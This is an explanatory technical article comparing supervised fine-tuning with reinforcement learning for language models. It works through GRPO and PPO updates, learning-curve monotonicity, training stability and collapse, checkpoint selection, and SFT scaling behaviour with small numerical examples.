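# Monotonicity and Training Reliability in Reinforcement Learning versus Supervised Fine-Tuning of Language Models

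## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways to train a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to continue ordinary text. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. In RL, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. Developers usually run SFT before RL. Practitioners often say that SFT steadily improves a model as they use more computing power, while RL can make a model worse. How far that is true depends largely on which quantity each method increases and where the answers come from.

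### Probabilities over tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To produce an answer, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

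$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens already written. RL researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute with, so nearly every formula below contains a logarithm.

### The SFT loss

SFT starts from a set of prompts with reference answers $y^\star$ and minimises the average negative log-probability of those answers:

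$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)\right]$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an answer is 0.69 if the model gives it probability 0.5 and 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare supervised fine-tuning to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's recorded actions and never receives a reward.

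During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding reference text, even where it would have written something different. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at each position as the model's probability vector minus a vector with a 1 at the reference token and 0 everywhere else. A step that lowers the loss therefore raises the reference token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

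### The RL objective and REINFORCE

RL maximises the expected reward of answers that the model itself samples:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward $r$ can come from a learned reward model, usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned on human judgements of which of two answers is better, so that it can score any text. A verifiable reward comes from a program instead, such as a unit test for code or a check of a numerical answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to work in late 2024 on Tülu 3, an openly released model. Verifiable rewards can be coarse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), an answer earns 1 if its final result is right and 0 otherwise,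 so a correct result after faulty reasoning still earns 1.

Nobody can differentiate through a unit test, or through the random draw of tokens that came before it. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

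In practice, RL samples an answer from the model, scores it, and takes an SFT step on that answer, with the step multiplied by the score. Davis and Recht (2025) similarly observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning in which the model being trained wrote the answers.

A gradient estimate from a few samples is noisy, so algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, typically an average score for the prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer does not change the expected gradient, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the model's own answers is zero. However, an answer that scores below the baseline now gets a negative weight, called a negative advantage, and the update makes it less probable.

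### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward and is typically as large as the language model. GRPO doesn't need this network because it calculates the baseline from the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt.

For a mathematics problem, the software might sample eight answers from the current model, of which a checker finds two correct. The correct answers receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43 in this case, giving advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division. Every token in an answer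 receives that answer's advantage, including tokens in false starts. The optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the two correct answers and lower that of the other six, averaging over all the prompts in the batch. The next step begins with new samples from the changed model. If all the answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

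Sampling is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. From the second step on, the answers come from a slightly older policy than the one under training. PPO, and GRPO after it, handle this with the importance ratio $\rho$, the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. They maximise

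$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. If $A$ is positive, the expression goes flat once the output's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, and the incentive to raise it further disappears. If $A$ is negative, the same happens after a fall of more than 20 per cent. Where the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays in force and pulls it back. On the first step of a batch every ratio is 1, and clipping has no effect.

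*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports the original clipping experiments, which trained networks on seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on policy updates, the average was −0.39, mainly because training on one task, a running cheetah, left the policy far worse than random. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and clipping restrains policy updates without guaranteeing improvement.

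A KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves, but over the whole run rather than within one batch, as clipping does. It subtracts from the objective a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before RL began. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes both clipping and a KL penalty. Lambert reports that many developers have stopped using the penalty with the move to verifiable rewards.

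### An example with three answers

In this example, a prompt has only three possible answers, each a single token. The model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third is correct. SFT uses the third as its reference answer. RL samples answers and gives a reward of 1 for the third and 0 for the others. The table shows each method's direction of improvement on the logits, and the probabilities after one step of size 1 in that direction.

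| | First answer (wrong) | Second answer (wrong) | Third answer (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SFT gradient | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Exact RL gradient | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Probability after an SFT step | 0.459 | 0.216 | 0.325 |
| Probability after an RL step | 0.681 | 0.205 | 0.114 |

The expected RL gradient points in the same direction as the SFT gradient but is a tenth as long, because the model's probability of success is 0.1. REINFORCE without a baseline samples the correct answer one time in ten and then takes exactly the SFT step. The other nine times, the reward is zero and the parameters don't change. Adding a baseline changes the individual steps but not their average.

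If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.001, SFT raises its logit with a gradient of 0.999, while the exact RL gradient is about 0.001, so RL learns little from answers the model rarely gives. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this comparison to any prompt with right and wrong answers. If $p$ is the probability of success, RL follows $\nabla p$, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, follows $\nabla \log p$, which is $\nabla p$ divided by $p$. The paper also expands $\log p$ as an infinite series and proves that ordinary RL optimizes only the first term.

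GRPO reduces the effect by dividing by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that, in the idealised case of very large groups, this divides $\nabla p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The factor is then a third instead of a tenth for the model in the table, and about 0.03 for a success rate of 0.001. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* goes further by dividing by the number of correct answers in the group, which brings the update closer to maximum likelihood as the group grows. Neither rescaling helps when a group contains no correct answer, and a model that succeeds one time in a thousand will fail eight times in a row more than 99 per cent of the time.

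Small steps on hard prompts are not clearly a fault, though. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other rescaling, to the plain success rate. A sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them, which is to put all its probability on correct answers. The choice affects how the model changes during training, and with limited training it can affect how close the model gets to that optimum.

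### Fixed data and moving data

SFT and RL also differ in where the answers come from. An SFT dataset stays fixed throughout training, so developers can compute the loss on it exactly at any point. Expected reward is also a definite function of the weights if the prompts and scoring rule are fixed. But developers can only estimate it from answers generated by the current model, and every update changes the model that produces them.

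This feedback can help. In the example, the RL step raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.114, so the next batch contains more correct answers and the next gradient is larger. But the feedback also slows recovery from a bad update. If an update lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.01, the RL gradient on its logit shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.01, and the model improves more slowly than before. The SFT gradient rises from 0.9 to 0.99, because it is largest when the model gives the reference answer a low probability.

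*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes SFT for giving every reference answer the same weight throughout training, even answers the model has already mastered. In GRPO, by contrast, the baseline rises as the model improves, which shifts training away from what the model has mastered.

### SFT as reward-weighted learning

Several recent papers treat SFT as a special case of RL. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version, in which SFT is reward-weighted learning where every reward is +1 and the answers come from a fixed source independent of the model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples. A sample gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and each match is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid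 x)$. In the three-answer example, the model samples the correct answer one time in ten, so each match gets a weight of 10, which restores the full SFT gradient.

The algebra is right, but it describes a procedure that nobody runs. Wu and colleagues call it a "theoretical lens". Actual SFT trains directly on the reference answer without the model having to sample it, so it can teach an answer even if the model gives it a probability of one in a billion. The implied reward is also zero for a correct answer in different words, and SFT has no wrong answers to make less likely.

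*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that when the reward is sparse, SFT on successful answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces this bound to the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ and notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the policy that supplied the data. If the three-answer model supplies its own data and developers keep only the correct answer, the bound on the success rate $p$ is $0.1 \times (1 + \log(p/0.1))$. The bound is exact at the start, when $p = 0.1$, but it is only 0.26 when $p$ reaches 0.5 and 0.33 when $p$ reaches 1. SFT still pushes the model in a useful direction, but progress on the SFT objective becomes a poor measure of the reward.

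Wu and colleagues also removed the $1/\pi$ weight by multiplying the SFT loss on each token by the token's probability. For single-token answers like those in the table, this turns the SFT gradient into the exact RL gradient, with the data still fixed. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from 2024, ordinary SFT raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9 per cent to 18.0, and the modified loss raised it to 31.6. The modified loss did not always do better on other material. When Zhu and colleagues trained the older LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, ordinary SFT raised the average from 31.4 to 33.4 and the modified loss lowered it to 29.2, though the modified loss did better with 100,000 questions. They blame the drop on drift away from the original model. A simpler reason may also be that the modified loss gives the least weight to low-probability answers, which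 include medical facts that the model does not yet know.

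## What it means for training to improve monotonically or reliably

The common view that SFT improves a model steadily, while RL can make it worse, combines several claims. A quantity improves monotonically if it never gets worse as another quantity grows. A claim of monotonic improvement must therefore specify what grows, what improves, and whether this happens in every run or only on average.

### What grows, what improves, and in which runs

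The simplest approach is to vary the number of training steps, comparing a model at step 1,000 with the same model at step 500 of the same run. Developers can also vary the amount of data by training a separate model on each dataset size and comparing the finished models. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, call the plot over steps an epoch-wise learning curve and the plot over dataset sizes a sample-wise one. The two curves can move in different directions. For example, a model trained on 20,000 examples may beat one trained on 10,000 even if both got worse in their last few hundred steps. In RL, steps and data are harder to separate because every further step brings new answers sampled from the model.

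Compute is vaguer than either, because developers can use it for more steps, larger batches, more sampled answers per prompt, a larger model, or several attempts, keeping the best. Each use gives a different curve, so a formula fitted to RL compute holds only for the training recipe it was fitted on.

The choice of score on the vertical axis matters just as much. For SFT, it may be the loss on the training answers, the loss on held-out answers, or the share of new problems that the model solves. For RL, it may be the reward on training prompts, the reward on held-out prompts, or the performance that the developers actually want. These scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers three held-out questions with two options each, and gives the correct options probabilities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45. Its average loss is 0.70 and it gets one question right. If further training changes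 the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the model gets two questions right, but its average loss rises to 1.61.

Finally, two runs of one recipe differ because the software shuffles the data and samples answers at random, using a number called the seed to fix those choices. Someone who says that SFT improves steadily may mean that average held-out loss falls as the dataset grows, and by saying that RL gets worse, they may mean that one run lost accuracy after step 500. Both statements can be true, but together they don't show which method improves more reliably.

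### Convergence, stability and collapse

A run converges when its score settles towards a fixed value. A score that never falls and has an upper limit, as accuracy does at 100%, must converge, though possibly to a poor value. A run can also converge without improving monotonically, since its score can fall, recover and then settle. A flat curve is weak evidence that the model has reached its best score. Developers often reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards zero by the end of a run, and that flattens any curve.

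Stability covers more than steady improvement. Alibaba's Qwen team defines training as stable when the reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and the model's internal state changes "smoothly and without abrupt shifts" (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*). They monitor that state through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and through the KL divergence between the probabilities that the training software and the sampling software compute for the same model. By this definition, a run with a steadily rising reward is still unstable if its entropy suddenly drops.

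Other researchers use the word "stable" differently. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, call a run stable if they see no collapse before it ends, even if its performance fluctuates. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, test how training responds to a disturbance. They briefly raised the learning rate while training policies for a simulated running cheetah. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while two other RL algorithms, SAC and TD3, kept learning. All three had scored about the same before the disturbance, so their earlier training curves did not show this difference.

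Collapse usually means a large fall from which a run does not recover unaided, but researchers need a rule for identifying one in experiments. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) counts a collapse if the reward falls below half its current value within 50 steps and stays there for at least 10 consecutive steps. Any such rule is somewhat arbitrary. A run that lost 60 per cent of its reward for 20 steps and then regained all of it would count as a collapse under this rule.

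### Predictability and agreement between seeds

Training is predictable if developers can forecast its result, even if that result is bad. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, on competition mathematics with GRPO, and deliberately sampled answers from out-of-date weights. At each of four learning rates, the reward rose and then collapsed, with the collapses coming after 32, 64, 160 and 320 updates. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was the same each time, so the collapse was predictable. Three seeds gave the same four collapse times, although the method recorded them only in multiples of 32 updates.

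Halving the highest learning rate doubled the time before collapse but did not prevent it. A long period of rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a run won't collapse later. But when Song and colleagues cut the lowest of the four rates by a further fifth, the run lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

Runs with different seeds can also reach similarly good results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports RL on programming problems with three seeds per setting. After 6,000 steps, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 62 per cent of a hard test set, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1 point.

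Reliability has to be measured in more than one way. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposes separate measures for fluctuation within a run, differences between runs, the worst short-term drops, and the average of the worst final results. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) also distinguishes the steadiness of each run from agreement between seeds, and focuses on steadiness.

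### Four curves

The table applies these distinctions to four invented cases. Each shows accuracy in per cent at five points in training.

| Case | Accuracy | Monotonic in steps? | Settles? | Stable by the Qwen team's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens | 40, 55, 63, 65, 65 | Yes | Yes | Yes while it rises, if the internal measurements are smooth |
| Dips and recovers | 40, 58, 45, 65, 65 | No | Yes | No |
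| Peaks and falls | 40, 58, 65, 30, 30 | No | Yes, below where it started | No |
| Succeeds on four seeds of five | Four runs like the top row; one goes 40, 30, 12, 8, 8 | In four runs, and on average | Yes, at two very different levels | In four runs at most |

The run that flattens and the run that dips end with the same score, so comparing only final scores would not distinguish them. The run that later falls is ahead of both at the third measurement and would look like the best of the three if evaluation stopped there.

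In the last case, average accuracy over the five seeds rises from 40 to 53.6 and never falls, although one run loses most of its ability and no run ends near 53.6. The share of runs that end near the expected level, 80 per cent here, is more useful than the average. But five runs are too few to estimate that share precisely, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for four successes in five is about 28 to 99 per cent. If a recipe succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, a team that tries three seeds will see no failure about half the time.

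In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With plain GRPO, two seeds ended at 43.2 and 47.0 per cent accuracy and the other two both ended at 7.7. The mean was 26.4, more than 16 points from every result. When the software adjusted the difficulty of the puzzles to the model's progress, the four seeds ended between 25.1 and 58.9, and one of them dipped in the middle of training and recovered. Four seeds are too few to establish how often either method fails, but they show that an average can be misleading.

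### Risk monotonicity

For growing datasets, there is an exact definition. In machine learning theory, the risk $R_D(h)$ of a model $h$ is its expected loss on new examples from a distribution $D$. Let $A(S_n)$ be the model that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from a training set $S_n$ of $n$ random examples. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call the algorithm locally monotonic at $n$ if one more example does not raise the risk on average:

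$$\mathbb{E}_{S_{n+1} \sim D^{n+1}}\left[R_D(A(S_{n+1})) - R_D(A(S_n))\right] \leq 0$$

The average is necessary because any single example can be misleading. An algorithm is weakly monotonic if the inequality holds for every distribution on a given domain once $n$ is large enough, and globally monotonic if it holds from the first example on.

Many standard methods fail even the weak test. Loog and colleagues prove this for linear models without an intercept under three common losses, and for estimating the variance of a normal distribution by maximum likelihood. They judge each method by the loss it minimises, so the failures cannot come from a mismatch between the training and evaluation losses.

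One of their examples has only two possible data points, with inputs 1 and 0.1, and both have target 1. The model is a line through the origin with slope $h$, fitted by squared loss, so the best slope for a training set is $\sum xy / \sum x^2$. Suppose the point with input 1 has probability 0.001.

With one training example, the learner almost always gets the common point and fits a slope of 10. This slope has zero error on the common point and a squared error of 81 on the rare one, so the risk is $0.001 \times 81 = 0.081$. One time in a thousand, the learner gets the rare point instead and fits a slope of 1, which has a risk of about 0.809. The expected risk is $0.999 \times 0.081 + 0.001 \times 0.809$, or about 0.0817.

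With two examples, the chance of drawing one point of each kind is about 0.002. In that case the slope is $1.1/1.01$, or about 1.09, and the risk is about 0.793. The expected risk rises to about 0.0824, so the extra example makes the learner slightly worse on average. The rare point has a hundred times the influence of a common one, because its input is ten times larger and the fit weights each point by the square of its input. A second example nearly doubles the chance of drawing the rare point but barely reduces its effect on the slope.

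The expected risk keeps rising to about 0.096 at around 70 examples. It takes more than 600 examples for the risk to fall back below its value with one example. It eventually approaches about 0.074, the lowest risk that any line through the origin can achieve.

This is consistent with the theorems that guarantee good results from enough data. Loog and colleagues explain that those theorems set a falling upper limit on the risk, which can still rise and fall below that limit. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee quality. For example, an algorithm that only memorises the labels of inputs it has seen, and gives a default answer to everything else, is monotonic in its error rate.

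SFT is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which is monotonic in some cases. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves this for normal distributions with unknown covariance and gamma distributions with unknown scale, provided the data come from the assumed family. Language model training has no comparable guarantee, because nobody knows whether human text comes from a distribution the network can represent exactly, and training does not find the exact maximum of the likelihood.

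When a learner starts from a good position, getting worse at first can also be unavoidable. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes a learner that starts by giving heads and tails equal probability when the coin is fair. After one flip, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior moves the probabilities to one third and two thirds. The expected log loss rises from 0.693 to 0.752 because the initial probabilities were already correct. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, so training on a small new dataset can make it worse in a similar way.

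### Peaking and dipping

Learning-curve researchers distinguish two main ways in which more data can hurt. In one of these, called peaking, the error rises for a while and then falls again as the dataset grows. Peaking often happens when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, where the fitted model is very sensitive to small changes in the data. Deep learning researchers call it double descent. According to *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), it can also occur over training iterations.

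In dipping, the error reaches its lowest point at some finite amount of data, then rises and never returns to that low, even with unlimited data. Both names describe the error, so a model is dipping if its accuracy peaks, then falls and never returns to that peak.

According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires that the model class not contain the best possible answer and that training optimise something other than the evaluation score. The second condition is common in language model training, since SFT optimises log-probability while developers often care about how many problems the model solves, and RL may optimise an imperfect reward. The two-point example isn't dipping, because its risk eventually recovers, or peaking, because similar examples exist at any dataset size.

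These effects also occur outside constructed examples. Yan and colleagues trained standard classifiers on 72 real datasets of many sizes, with 25 repeats. They looked for the largest rise in error between any two sizes and tested whether chance could explain it. About 11 per cent of the curves were not monotonic; 7.1 per cent dipped and 4.4 per cent peaked. Their test could give false alarms up to 5 per cent of the time, so the figure for peaking is not convincing by itself. A few methods accounted for most of the problems, and the data were tables rather than text, so the percentages do not apply to language models.

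### Keeping the best checkpoint

Developers can make almost any training method monotonic by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, scoring each copy, and keeping the best one so far. The score of the model they keep cannot fall as training continues. For the run that peaks and falls, the scores 40, 58, 65, 30, 30 become 40, 58, 65, 65, 65.

This protects the developers, but it does not show whether training improves the model. It would work even if each step added random noise to the weights, because the developers could always return to the original model, which is also a checkpoint. It works equally well for SFT and RL, so it is no evidence of which improves the model more steadily. In the example, all the compute used after the third measurement was wasted.

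*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) applies the same idea to growing datasets. In each round, its algorithms train a new model on all the data so far and compare it with the best earlier one. The simplest version switches to the new model if it makes no more errors on fresh validation data. A second version averages the comparison over several splits of the data. The most cautious version switches only if a statistical test finds a significant improvement. If the test has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, a run of $n$ rounds is monotonic with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$. This bound falls quickly as $n$ grows, reaching 13 per cent after 40 rounds with $\alpha = 0.05$.

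In practice the cautious version got worse much less often than its guarantee allowed. On images of handwritten digits, it got worse in less than 1 per cent of rounds, compared with 27 per cent for ordinary training. Average error over the run was nearly the same, at 41 per cent for the cautious version and 42 per cent for ordinary training. Another learner, which used the validation data to tune its regularisation (a penalty on large weights), got worse in 45 per cent of rounds but had an average error of only 35 per cent. Someone who wants the best model may therefore reasonably accept training that sometimes makes it worse.

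Caution can also slow learning. With little validation data, the test may fail to detect real improvements, and the algorithm Viering and colleagues designed can then keep an old model indefinitely. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) raises the question of whether monotonicity always slows learning. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, shows that for bounded losses a learner can be made monotonic with high probability while keeping essentially the same guaranteed rate of learning. He also requires the risk to approach the best achievable level, since an algorithm that always returns the same model is monotonic too. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2021) goes further for two-class classification, with a rule that approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution and whose average error never increases.

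For language models, the main practical difficulty is that the score used to select a checkpoint is noisy. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and developers test each on a different random set of 100 problems, the highest score will average about 69 per cent. The extra 9 points are due to chance, which can also make a slightly worse checkpoint score highest. Larger test sets reduce the problem but require more compute.

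A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies world models, which learn to simulate an environment so that an agent can plan in it. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed while their validation loss kept improving, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have missed the failure. With the same seed, training collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another, so even a fixed seed does not guarantee a repeatable result.

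Developers can also train several times and keep the best run. Plain GRPO failed half the time in the small sample from Pant and colleagues. At that failure rate, three independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success and use three times the compute of a single run.

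## Why supervised fine-tuning usually improves steadily, and where it does not

The reference answers in SFT never change, so the loss on them is a fixed function of the weights, and when that function is smooth, small enough steps downhill always lower it. This guarantees only a lower training loss, and performance on new problems can get worse while that loss falls.

### Convex in the logits but not in the weights

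At a single position, the SFT loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^\star) = \log \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{y^\star}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. This function of the logits is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Its curvature in any direction $u$ equals the variance of the entries of $u$ under the model's probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. A convex function has no false minima, so if developers could adjust the logits directly, gradient descent would never settle at a poor solution.

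The expected reward in RL lacks this property. With two possible answers, the success rate is an S-shaped function of the difference between their logits.

But training adjusts weights, and the logits depend on them nonlinearly. Suppose a network has two possible answers, where the wrong answer's logit is fixed at 0 and the correct answer's logit is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ab})$. It is 0.018 when both weights are 2 and when both are −2, but 0.693 at the midpoint, where both are 0, so the loss is not convex in the weights. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent starting there would never move.

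Convexity in the logits therefore doesn't guarantee that SFT finds the best weights. Steady improvement needs less than that, however.

### The descent lemma

Suppose the gradient of the loss changes gradually, so that moving the weights a distance $d$ changes it by at most $\beta d$. The descent lemma then limits the loss after one gradient step of size $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$L(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)) \leq L(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\beta\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$$

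If the step size $\eta$ is below $2/\beta$ and the gradient is not zero, the loss must fall. The proof bounds the loss from above with a parabola. The step lowers the parabola in proportion to $\eta$, while the curvature raises it in proportion to $\eta^2$, so the decrease outweighs the increase when the step is small.

We can apply the lemma to the earlier example with three answers. For a loss on logits, $\beta$ is at most ½, so any step size below 4 lowers the loss. The SFT gradient had a squared length of 1.34, so the lemma guarantees that a step size of 1 lowers the loss by at least 1.0. The loss actually fell by 1.18, from 2.30 to 1.12.

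Nobody knows a useful value of $\beta$ for a large network, so researchers look instead at sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss at the current weights. If the loss is $5w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the sharpness is 10 and the threshold $2/\beta$ is 0.2. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 10\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.19 that factor is −0.9, so $w$ changes sign at each step but gets closer to the minimum. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and the loss grows by 21 per cent with every step.

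Nothing in the lemma is specific to SFT. It would apply equally to a smooth expected reward if developers could compute the exact gradient.

### Noisy gradients and large steps

SFT software doesn't normally compute the exact gradient either. It estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. If the estimate is right on average and has variance $\sigma^2$, the lemma holds only on average and gains a term:

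$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{\text{new}})] \leq L(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\beta\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 + \frac{\beta\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

As the model approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the noise may not. Progress is then no longer guaranteed, and the loss can fluctuate above the minimum. A lower learning rate brings it closer, which is one reason developers reduce the rate towards the end of a run.

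SFT gets a lot of information from each example. A reference answer of 2,000 tokens contributes 2,000 terms to the gradient, each non-zero unless the model already gives the reference token all the probability, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. Many of the SFT terms are small, though. In an experiment from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026), the model's most probable token already matched the reference about 76 per cent of the time after one pass through the data.

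O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how often SFT becomes unstable. They planned 1,008 runs on nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using four datasets from commercial customers. Most runs used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. At the highest of five LoRA learning rates, 38 of the 144 runs never beat the original model on held-out loss, and another 24 ended well above their own lowest loss. None of the other 864 runs had either problem.

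This is good evidence that SFT is reliable at sensible learning rates, but the conditions were favourable. The training answers had all passed the customer's own evaluation, and no run repeated its data.

The same team also compared a constant learning rate with one that declined over the run on Qwen3-8B. At a low rate, keeping it constant helped slightly. At their recommended rate, it raised the final loss by an average of 0.045 nats (the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms). At three times the recommended rate, the constant-rate runs finished with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their best checkpoints.

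The lemma does not fully explain why ordinary learning rates work. In experiments with exact gradients, the sharpness of a neural network tends to rise during training until it reaches $2/\eta$, the limit of the lemma's condition, and then oscillates around that value. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) point out in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that nobody has proved that language models behave this way, since they train on noisy batches with optimisers that adapt the step size.

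### What improves smoothly in scaling studies

Fine-tuning has scaling laws like those for pretraining, and the quantity they describe is held-out loss. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no model size can get below. For LoRA, $\alpha$ was between 0.31 and 0.40 depending on the dataset. For training all the weights it was between 0.40 and 0.51. With an exponent of 0.35, a model ten times larger has 55 per cent less loss above the floor. Each fit used only six model sizes, so the exponents are uncertain.

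Increasing the number of fresh examples from 5,000 to 15,000 also lowered the held-out loss for all three model sizes on both datasets. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula of the same shape for data, in which the loss falls quickly at first and then levels off.

A formula of this shape can only decrease, so it cannot describe overfitting. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier laws for models that match search queries to documents. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats power laws as local descriptions of data because their slope can differ between experimental regimes.

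Accuracy improves less smoothly than loss. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 16.7 per cent with 10,000 examples to 19.1 per cent with 30,000, and was the same with 100,000. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a set of reasoning examples of mixed quality barely changed average accuracy, and mathematics accuracy fell by 4.92 per cent. Adding 0.4 per cent more examples, all of high quality, raised the average.

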